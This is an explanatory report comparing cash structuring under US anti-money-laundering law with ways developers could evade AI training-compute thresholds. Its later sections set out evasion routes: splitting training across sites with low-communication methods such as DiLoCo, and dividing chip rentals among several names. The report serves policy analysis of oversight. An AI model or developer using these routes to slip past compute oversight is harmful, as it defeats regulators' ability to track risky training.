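# Evasion by small actors in money laundering and in AI computing

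## What is being compared, and the terms needed

In banking law, structuring means splitting a transaction so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Launderers learned to stay under that figure, and lawmakers responded by extending the law towards individuals and their small deposits. Since 2023, governments have written a similar threshold into rules on artificial intelligence. These rules place duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model, an amount that only organisations with very large budgets can reach. Would monitoring large training runs lead to monitoring individuals, as it did with large cash transactions?

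The argument that it would has four steps:

1. Evaders can split the regulated quantity cheaply.
2. The parts add up to the same harm as the whole.
3. Regulators respond by reaching smaller units.
4. The end point is oversight of individuals.

Cash easily meets the first two conditions. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one deposit of $90,000, and splitting the money takes a few trips to the bank. Whether computing can be split, and whether the pieces are useful separately, depends on how developers build AI models, so some terms need defining first.

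### Training, inference and the unit of account

An AI model of the kind these rules address is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides a model's life into development and deployment, and describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. The thresholds apply to the total computation used in development, so downloading a finished model and running it on a home machine adds nothing to that total.

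Compute, the field's word for computing power, covers both the hardware and the amount of work it does, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) notes. The work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by twenty-six zeros. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the speedometer reading. For example, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week.

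Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For language models the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut their training text. The six comes from the mechanics of training. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about twice as much again, four more. A model with 10 billion parameters (10^10) and 10 trillion tokens of training text (10^13) therefore takes about 6×10^23 FLOP. Doubling both the model and the text quadruples the compute. The formula is approximate, and for designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, N stands for the parameters in use. Its attraction for a regulator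 is that a developer knows N and D in advance, so both sides can estimate the total before the run begins.

A cluster is a set of chips that works as a single system. Sastry and colleagues allow that the chips may be in different places, though developers usually keep them in one data centre because sending data between sites slows the work. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a cluster size, above which legal duties apply. Sixteen chips of the current workhorse type can perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, so a patient developer can get around a limit on cluster size by training for longer, but not a limit on total training compute. However, a limit on cluster size applies even when the owner has not yet said what the hardware is for.

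Regulators chose compute because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, as Sastry and colleagues observe, whereas chips are physical goods, and a few companies dominate their supply chain. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) add in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that advanced training needs tens of thousands of chips, too many for anyone to buy or run unnoticed. Chip sellers and cloud companies therefore have roughly the same role here as banks have in the reporting of cash.

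### Thresholds in force, revoked and proposed

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026; some provisions start on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Treaty proposed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22; no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | Proposal only |

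Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, manage its risks and report serious incidents. The provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The threshold is unchanged after the amendments of July 2026, according to the European Commission's consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The dates for California come from the National Law Review.

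The treaty is by far the strictest of the four. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues designed it for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. An H100-equivalent is a unit of hardware equal to one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a standard for comparison. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

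California counts the computing used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU's count is also cumulative, and a recital to the AI Act extends it to the generation of synthetic training data. These rules resemble adding up several cash deposits made on one day. They prevent the crudest form of compute structuring (splitting or altering computing work so that it falls below a threshold), in which a developer trains in three stages and declares each one separately.

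Heim and Koessler prefer to count only the compute used in the main training run. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent, and that other developers repeat it so often that nobody could keep the measurement up to date. They also report that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a model can be much more capable than their count would suggest. The 1 percent figure dates from 2024, before reinforcement learning took up a large share of the training compute for some models.

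### Where the four steps are in dispute

Heim and Koessler list the difficulty of evasion among the merits of a training compute threshold. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable, and so less risky, model. This argument works for a developer who shrinks a run to fit under the threshold, but not for one who keeps the run at full size and hides that size by spreading it over several sites or customer names. How hard that is to do depends on engineering and record-keeping.

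The same reasoning counts more strongly against the claim that the parts add up. Ten models, each trained with a tenth of the compute, do not combine into the model that the full amount would have produced. The pieces of a divided training run are useful only if they are merged into one set of parameters, and cash has no equivalent requirement. The exception is harm that doesn't require much compute. Heim and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which outperformed humans at predicting the shapes of proteins after fewer than 10^23 training operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 used. A specialised model with a dangerous skill, trained with that much compute, would fall below every general threshold now in force without any evasion.

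The texts make some provision for reaching smaller units. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency with power to lower its compute limit for the same reason. None of these provisions concerns splitting. Cash rules were extended to smaller amounts because people divided their money, whereas compute rules would have to reach smaller units even if every developer were honest, because the same capability had become easier to reach.

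A threshold can also be raised. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to do so over time. Regulators may learn that the models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more developers who can't easily afford the paperwork. Article 51 provides for amending the number but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it.

On the last step, Scher and colleagues come closest to endorsing the argument. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and infer that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think that nobody should. They propose restricting research into better algorithms to stop the decline before it reaches that point. Others try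 to rule out monitoring individuals from the start. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from governance altogether. Heim and colleagues would apply know-your-customer checks (a provider's duty to establish who its customers are) only to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing. Pistillo and colleagues count it as an advantage of thresholds that they spare small companies, universities and individual researchers. Nobody in this literature wants to monitor individuals, but they disagree about whether a regime can keep working without doing so.

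### How much a small actor can buy

In training, an H100 does about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s does 4×10^19 per second, and so reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. One consumer graphics card working at 10^14 FLOP per second would need about 32,000 years to do the same amount of computation.

Few evaders would rely on a single card, since anyone can rent better hardware by the hour. In this report, a small actor is a person or group that can spend up to about $1 million on compute and has no data centre of its own. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a round figure for the rental price, $1 million buys 400,000 hours. At 4×10^14 FLOP per second, that comes to about 6×10^23 FLOP.

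Prices in late 2026 are somewhat higher. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals from specialist AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). One such company, Nebius, raised its list price to $4.50 on 1 October (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*). At those three prices, $1 million buys 5.3×10^23, 4.1×10^23 and 3.2×10^23 FLOP respectively.

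Chip rents have been rising, which hurts small buyers. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise in H100 rents since January at 35 percent. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive as saying that some customers renewed multiyear rentals of that chip generation at up to twice the original rate. Rents also vary with the provider, the type of service and the contract, according to S&P Global Energy, which now publishes daily assessments of H100 rents.

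So 6×10^23 is slightly high at current rents, and it leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts. It could also be too low, because the speed of 4×10^14 FLOP per second assumes the 16-bit arithmetic common in training and a chip that achieves about 40 percent of its rated speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent in their own cost estimates, which would come to about 10^15 FLOP per second on an H100. A small actor skilled enough to manage that would get about 1.3×10^24 FLOP for the same money at the October index price. An error of two or three times in either direction matters little because the thresholds are ten times apart.

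A small actor's 6×10^23 FLOP is about 1/170 of California's threshold and 1/17 of the EU's. At $2.74 an hour, reaching California's would cost about $190 million and reaching the EU's about $19 million. Small actors can't afford that, so for now they fall outside both laws and have no reason to split up their computing to stay below the thresholds. But the same 6×10^23 FLOP is six times the revoked order's biological threshold and more than half the size of the run that the proposed treaty would ban. The treaty's monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP, a run that costs about $19,000, which many private individuals could afford.

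Small actors might still reach the capabilities that the thresholds guard in four ways. They could split one training run across many sites, pooling hardware that none of them could assemble in one place. They could divide chip purchases, cloud rentals and user accounts among several names, much as launderers do in smurfing, which is structuring by several people or accounts. They could wait, because better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Or they could skip training and run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download.

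## How splitting cash deposits widened anti-money-laundering law

### A duty on banks alone

The Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970, requires banks and other financial institutions to report certain transactions to the government. According to Irvine and King's *The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986* (1987), legislators were mainly worried about Americans hiding money in foreign banks, but the Act also covered cash within the United States. The Act set no reporting threshold, so the Treasury set one of $10,000 in a 1972 regulation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A bank that handled more than that in cash had to file a currency transaction report (CTR) with the customer's name, address and taxpayer number.

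The Act also allowed the Treasury to demand reports from any other participant in a transaction. The Treasury never did so, and Irvine and King note that nobody has explained why. So a customer who brought in $50,000 in cash had no duty to report anything himself, and much of the later law exists because of this gap.

*The Cash Connection* (President's Commission on Organized Crime, 1984) reported that the government did not enforce the Act vigorously for most of its first decade, so launderers had little need to split deposits. When a task force called Operation Greenback began work in Florida in 1980, its investigators found people walking up to teller windows with bags full of cash (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Some bank officials ignored the reporting rule because nobody had enforced it, and others took bribes. As the investigation tightened, criminals sent runners to make $9,000 deposits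 at 20 branches a day. CTR filings rose from 121,000 in 1979 to 535,000 in 1983, although the threshold had not changed.

Splitting happened before then. In 1979 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank chairman who had divided a $45,000 loan into five loans of $9,000. But splitting became an industry only once the reports had consequences. Laws with compute thresholds are new and regulators have barely begun to apply them, so a lack of known evasion so far is weak evidence of how developers will behave later.

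### The price of splitting

Police and prosecutors called the couriers smurfs, after the small blue cartoon characters. In March 1985 a federal court in Los Angeles convicted seven Colombians on charges of laundering $9.1 million through more than 500 bank branches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smurf-Buster Role Makes Banks Edgy* (1985). A smurf usually exchanged the cash for cashier's checks, which draw on the bank's own funds and are easy to send abroad. Officials told the newspaper that a good smurf could visit 20 banks and convert $150,000 in a day, usually for a 3 percent commission.

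Suppose a launderer has $1 million and deposits it $9,900 at a time. The number of deposits is the total divided by the size of each, rounded up:

1,000,000 / 9,900 = 101.01, so 102 deposits

The last deposit is only $100. One courier visiting 20 banks a day finishes on the sixth day, and six couriers can finish in one day. The launderer loses only the 3 percent commission, which is $30,000 on $1 million.

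Lowering the reporting threshold makes splitting deposits more expensive. If banks had to report everything above $1,000, depositing $1 million unreported would take 1,011 deposits of $990. With a threshold of $200, it would take 5,026 deposits of $199. The commission in the first example was about $294 per visit. At that rate, couriers would cost $297,000 under the $1,000 threshold and more than the full million under the $200 threshold. These are upper estimates, because couriers would probably accept less for smaller sums. But each reduction would also produce reports on many people with nothing to hide, and lawmakers tried other remedies first.

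### The courts disagree and Congress creates an offence

In the early 1980s, only banks had a legal duty to report large cash deposits, so prosecutors charged customers who split their deposits under two general criminal statutes. One punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a federal offence, and prosecutors argued that these customers had caused the bank's failure to file a report. The other forbids concealing a material fact from the government by a trick or scheme. It applies only to people with a duty to disclose the fact, and some courts held that the customer's duty followed from the bank's.

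The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, accepted this reasoning in *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983). The defendant and an accomplice had bought $185,200 in cashier's checks at 11 institutions, using 21 cash transactions of less than $10,000 each. The court thought that letting the defendant go would condone schemes designed to deprive the Treasury of information.

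Two years later the First Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Anzalone*. The defendant had also bought several cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, but the court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that neither the Act nor the regulations told customers to disclose anything, and that a criminal law must be clear enough for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. The judges added that defining new crimes was a job for Congress. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Varbel* (1986), reversing the conviction of a lawyer who, in an FBI sting, had advised an undercover agent on laundering supposed cocaine profits through an offshore bank. The Eighth Circuit also ruled against the government in *United States v. Larson* (1986), according to the Justice Department's 1988 brief *Carlos Lafaurie, Petitioner v. United States of America*, which lists the decisions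 on each side. By 1988 the Second, Fourth and Tenth Circuits had sided with the Eleventh, and the Seventh had joined the First, Eighth and Ninth.

Part of the difficulty was that the theory that a customer had caused a bank to break its duty suited customers who used one bank far better than those who used several, and smurfs increasingly used several. Instructions on the CTR form already required banks to treat multiple transactions by one person in one day as a single transaction, if they were aware of them. Someone who bought two $9,000 checks at the same bank in a day was therefore hiding a total that the bank should have reported. If they bought one check at each of two banks instead, neither bank had anything to report.

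Congress settled the matter in October 1986 with the Money Laundering Control Act, which added section 5324 to Title 31 of the US Code. The section prohibits anyone, for the purpose of evading the reporting requirement, from causing a bank to omit a report or file a false one, or from structuring a transaction "with one or more domestic financial institutions". In its report on an identical earlier provision, the Senate Judiciary Committee said the provision would codify the decision in *Tobon-Builes* and negate those in *Anzalone* and *Varbel*. The committee also explained that structuring would be an offence whether or not any single transaction was reportable, so the provision would cover a customer who used two banks. The Act also made money laundering itself a federal crime, as the President's Commission had urged in 1984. The reason for section 5324, at least, is on record, because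 the committees wrote that people were splitting transactions and that courts were letting some of them go.

The Supreme Court narrowed the offence in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Criminal penalties then required a "willful" violation, and a sharply divided Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, not just that banks report large cash transactions. According to *Structuring*, an entry in the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, agents had generally not collected such evidence, so many pending cases had to end. Courts then applied the decision retroactively, and people with old convictions began petitioning to overturn them. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from structuring cases with effect from 23 September 1994, and prosecutors have since needed to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

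The offence of splitting cash transactions, which Congress wrote for drug couriers, can also apply to people whose money is lawful. Bank representatives told GAO that some customers, uncomfortable about giving personal details, cancel a large cash transaction or break it into smaller ones. Breaking it up may be a federal crime, and the bank has to report it.

### How the rules came to cover smaller sums

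An offence defined by the depositor's purpose sets no minimum size for each deposit, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing the pattern of deposits. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up the cash transactions they knew were made by or for the same person in one business day. GAO describes the rule as a response to structuring. The rule covers deposits at different branches, at cash machines and through some armoured-car services, and banks must total them both for the person who hands over the money and for the person who benefits.

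In practice, the rule affects transactions well below $10,000. A teller who takes $4,000 in the morning cannot know whether the same person will bring $7,000 in the afternoon. Some banks that GAO interviewed therefore record who is making each transaction of $500 or more, or every transaction regardless of size. Three large banks interpret the rule differently and do not collect this information below $10,000. This is the clearest case in the cash rules of a measure against splitting that led some banks to routinely identify individuals, even for amounts far below the unchanged threshold.

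Aggregation can also make reports too broad. One large bank described reports naming more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that such reports lump together unrelated people and obscure the money trail. A bank can add up only the deposits it sees in its own branches on one day, so a courier can still evade the rule by using 20 different banks. Customer checks by individual cloud companies would have the same limit.

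Suspicious activity reports (SARs) partly fill that gap. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require institutions to file one when they suspect illicit activity, including cash transactions split to stay below the CTR threshold. A bank can file a SAR on a pattern that extends over weeks, even if no daily total passes $10,000. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 structuring activities in SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened structuring SARs through the main government portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022.

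Officials from most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals know about CTRs and change their behaviour to avoid them. Many of the officials thought this was useful, because people who split their cash make themselves visible in other ways. A threshold can therefore help investigators even when criminals never cross it, as long as someone can see that they are staying below it.

Any sum of money, however small, can seem suspicious, and bankers saw that reporting suspicions could harm innocent customers before Congress required banks to do it. In a Maryland case that the Los Angeles Times described in 1985, a bank security officer called the police about a customer with $800 in sequentially numbered bills, and officers arrested him on suspicion of robbery. The money was his income tax refund, and he successfully sued the bank for invasion of privacy. Walt Fisher, chief auditor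 of a Los Angeles bank, told the newspaper that bank officers could not become law officers and that the campaign against money laundering would start to affect innocent people.

Other rules set lower thresholds for particular products. From 13 August 1990, banks had to keep records on anyone who bought bank checks, money orders or traveller's checks with between $3,000 and $10,000 in cash. According to a notice reproduced by BankersOnline, drug dealers had learned about the questions banks asked at $10,000 and had started coming in more often with smaller amounts. The lower threshold was also a direct response to splitting, but it applied only to the instruments that smurfs liked to buy.

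### The border orders of 2025 and 2026

The largest cut in the threshold came in March 2025, when the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, issued a geographic targeting order. Such an order imposes extra reporting on businesses in a named area for up to 180 days at a time. This one required every money services business in 30 ZIP codes of Texas and California to file a CTR for each cash transaction of more than $200, instead of the usual $10,000. These businesses transfer money, cash checks and sell money orders outside the banking system, often for people who send small sums to relatives.

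McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) describes the lawsuit that followed. More than a million people lived in the area the order covered. Some of the covered ZIP codes were surrounded by exempt ones, so customers could often find an exempt business nearby. A wilful violation carried a civil fine of up to $71,545, and even a negligent one could cost $1,430. Novedades y Servicios, a single-owner business in San Diego, estimated that the reports would take between 14.8 and 17.26 extra hours of work for each day of trading. During the one week the order was in effect there, the shop lost 50 to 60 percent of the in-store customers to whom the owner explained the new requirements. A competitor outside the area was a five-minute drive away.

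A district court granted a preliminary injunction against FinCEN's reporting order in May 2025, and a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit affirmed it on 13 July 2026. FinCEN had used a power to issue orders, but the judges held that this one was probably a rule in effect, because it applied to a whole class of unnamed businesses and rested on general findings about cartels. An agency must publish a proposal and take comments before it makes a rule, and FinCEN had not done so. The panel also thought the order was probably arbitrary, because the only evidence that anyone had considered the cost to businesses was an undated, heavily redacted draft memorandum. One judge dissented and would have sent the case back for more evidence of harm, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN's reporting order* (2026). The injunction protects only businesses in the Southern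 District of California, and the case continues.

FinCEN had meanwhile replaced the order in September 2025 with one that raised the reporting threshold from $200 to $1,000 and added two Arizona counties, Santa Cruz and Yuma, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs To Comply with FinCEN's* (2025). Officials wanted to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses", according to the trade press report *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. A third order in March 2026 extended the reporting requirement to New Mexico.

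The fourth and current order, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), took effect on 3 September 2026 and runs to 1 March 2027. It keeps the $1,000 limit and covers specified ZIP codes in five Texas counties and three New Mexico counties. It no longer covers California or Arizona. Businesses must check and record the customer's identity before completing a transaction. The order exempts businesses protected by an injunction against the original order, including some in Texas. The ordinary $10,000 rule remains in force.

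The border orders support the premise less strongly than one might expect from their low thresholds. FinCEN said in announcing the September order that its purpose was to fight drug cartels and the money laundering associated with them. The statute permits such orders either to carry out the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act or to prevent evasion of it. FinCEN cites both grounds but does not claim that the problem was customers splitting transactions to stay below $10,000. However, customers can also evade the new $1,000 threshold, and FinCEN encourages businesses to voluntarily report any transactions conducted to stay below it.

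### Inflation and the fixed threshold

The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972, so inflation alone has extended the rule to smaller deposits. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 had the same purchasing power as $72,880 in 2023. A $10,000 deposit in 2023 was therefore worth about $1,370 in 1972 dollars, an amount the original rule would not have covered.

Banks filed 12.9 million CTRs in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023, an increase of 62 percent. Inflation is one reason for the increase, and automation is another. Software vendors told GAO that automated systems find and add up transactions better than tellers do. The shift from cash to cards has tended to reduce filings. Using the reports on file, GAO found that if the Treasury had indexed the threshold to prices, institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer CTRs in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of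 $20,000 would have removed 65 percent of the 2023 reports.

From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of the 167 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) filed in those years. When GAO included several agencies' internal systems, it found that agencies had opened less than 3 percent of the ten-year total in 2023 alone. Neither percentage measures usefulness exactly, because an investigator can open a report without using it, or read some details in the search results without leaving a record. Agencies value CTRs as a database to search for names. An estimated 96 percent of agencies had used CTRs in the three years before GAO's survey, and 76 percent thought that a higher reporting threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators could trace about 35 new cases a year to CTRs between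 2020 and 2022.

Police support for the low threshold helps explain why it has lasted. FinCEN looked at the threshold in 2004 and 2019 and left it unchanged. Congress ordered the Treasury to review it by January 2022, but the Treasury had still not reported in July 2024. Homeland Security investigators told GAO that a higher threshold would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the limit, which matters in structuring cases. But this is a reason to keep an existing threshold, and they gave it long after inflation had lowered the threshold's real value.

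Banks bear most of the reporting cost. FinCEN's estimates imply about $3.40 per report, while some banks and credit unions put the cost at $10 to $81. When GAO asked representatives of 13 banks and credit unions which alternative would reduce their burden most, seven wanted to replace CTRs with suspicion reports. The other six preferred to send data on every cash transaction straight to FinCEN, with no threshold, because that would be less burdensome than working out which transactions had to be reported. Cheap automated reporting could therefore extend oversight to the smallest transactions even if no one were evading the rules.

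### How much of the expansion evasion explains

The main changes since 1972 have different causes.

| Change | What it brought in | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 1972 onwards | Sums worth about a seventh of the original amount by 2023 | Inflation |
| Cash reports by other trades and businesses, 1984 | Receipts above $10,000, including related payments | New kinds of business |
| Structuring offence, 1986 | Customers who split cash to avoid a report | Splitting |
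| Adding up the day's transactions, 1987 | Several small transactions by or for one person | Splitting |
| Records of cash purchases of checks and money orders, 1990 | Purchases of $3,000 to $10,000 | Splitting |
| Suspicious activity reports, authorised 1992 | Suspected crime, including split transactions | Mixed |
| Border orders, 2025 and 2026 | Cash transactions from $200, later $1,000, in certain places | Mainly drug cartels |

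Evasion explains little of the number of reports. At least 18.8 million of the 20.9 million CTRs filed in 2023 would have been unnecessary if the threshold had been indexed to inflation. Suspicion reports that year recorded more than 900,000 structuring activities, about a twentieth as many. The comparison is rough because one suspicion report can record several activities, and some CTRs exist only because the 1987 rule adds small transactions together. Inflation can itself lead to structuring. As prices rise, more people with lawful cash find themselves near $10,000, and some of them split it. GAO expects that a higher threshold might also reduce the number of structuring reports.

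Evasion explains much more of the law's expansion when that expansion is measured by legal powers. Splitting led Congress to make customers criminally liable where only banks had been, and it led the Treasury to add up a person's transactions over a whole day instead of treating each one separately. The committee reports of 1986 and GAO's account of the 1987 rule are good evidence of this. Splitting only partly explains suspicion reports, because they also help combat tax evasion, fraud and other crimes. Later concerns such as terrorism finance and sanctions added duties unrelated to splitting.

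In more than fifty years, no government response to splitting has lowered the general threshold of $10,000. Lower thresholds have applied only to particular products, trades and places, and FinCEN raised the lowest of them fivefold within six months. The premise that evasion drove the law towards individuals is about half right. Evasion accounts for most of the early changes in who is liable and how banks count, but for very little of the growth in the number of people reported. Most of that growth came from inflation, which made the fixed dollar threshold stricter. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, becomes looser as training methods improve. If regulators responded to split compute use as Congress and the Treasury responded to split deposits, they would first forbid splitting, add up each customer's use and ask providers to report suspicious patterns. The threshold could stay the same,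 but providers might start identifying small customers to add up their use, as some banks do for amounts from $500.

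## Splitting one training run across many sites

A launderer can get $19,800 into the banking system by having two couriers deposit $9,900 each at different banks, and the couriers never need to communicate. Chips that train one model together, however, have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. Until recently, only the cabling in and around a data centre could carry that much data, so developers have concentrated training in a small number of very large sites.

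### What the chips have to exchange

A computer trains a model on batches of text. After each batch, it calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter, and applies the corrections before starting the next batch. Meta used about 16,000 chips for two months to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Training it on one of those chips alone would have taken more than 2,600 years.

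*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the main ways to divide the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch, and the groups must pool their gradients before any of them can start the next batch. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the chip with the next layers. In tensor parallelism, several chips split individual multiplications between them and must exchange results after every one or two multiplications. Some models also contain many specialised parts, called experts, which developers can place on different chips. Large runs combine these methods. The developers of Falcon-180B trained 64 copies of the model at once, cut each copy into 8 stages and spread each stage over 8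 chips, for a total of 4,096 chips.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, limits how far apart the copies can be. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example with DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second. Suppose each site sends and receives one 32-bit number per parameter for every batch:

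2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. If each update required an 8-day exchange between sites, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange would take under ten minutes on such a connection only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

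Memory is the other obstacle for anyone with ordinary hardware. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameters, the gradients and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. In simple data parallelism, every site would therefore need nearly 11 terabytes to train a model with 671 billion parameters. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes. Even an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 128 gigabytes, or four such cards.

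Distance also adds a delay that a faster link can't remove. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a message takes at least 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km. Epoch AI assumes about 9 microseconds for a message between chips in one cluster. With tensor parallelism, a model of 120 layers needs about 480 exchanges for each update, which take about 4 milliseconds in total inside a cluster and 11.5 seconds across 4,800 km. Tensor parallelism therefore stays inside the data centre, and most attempts to spread a run over long distances use data parallelism.

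### What makes a large site visible

The largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts of power, about as much as 80,000 households use, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Sites have grown quickly. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis drew 350 megawatts when Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* appeared. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts.

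A developer can't easily buy that much electricity without anyone noticing. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, although some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power for a time. Buying the chips is just as noticeable. Anthropic's New Carlisle site hosts about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that many would cost more than $9 billion. A bank, by contrast, usually learns of a large cash deposit only when the customer comes in to make it.

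### Training with fewer exchanges

The method behind most current attempts to train over slow links is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It lets the copies of a model drift apart for a while before bringing them back together:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the training text.
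2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps and corrects only its own copy.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
4. The sites apply the average as one large correction to the shared starting point, and all begin the next round from the same parameters.

The last step includes momentum, which carries part of the previous round's correction into the next. Douillard and colleagues found that this gave a much better model than averaging the parameters. They could let the sites train separately for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. On the home connections in Epoch's example, exchanging data 500 times less often would by itself cut 5,000 years to about ten.

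Developers then make each exchange smaller. Quantisation rounds the numbers so that each takes fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later updates. A method called SparseLoCo, from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), combines these techniques with DiLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. From each block of 4,096 numbers, their system sent only 64, with 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

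4,096 × 32 bits / (64 × 14 bits) = 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Each exchange was therefore about 146 times smaller than the full list of 32-bit numbers. The sites in that run exchanged updates every 30 steps, so the total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than with a full exchange at every step. The same reduction would cut Epoch's 5,000 years to a little over one year, but it would not reduce the 11 terabytes of memory.

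Sites can also communicate while they compute. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them one after another. The sites still have to keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken site delays them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes this requirement. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, gives more weight to sites that processed more text, and lets the others rejoin later. The sites can also use different generations of chip.

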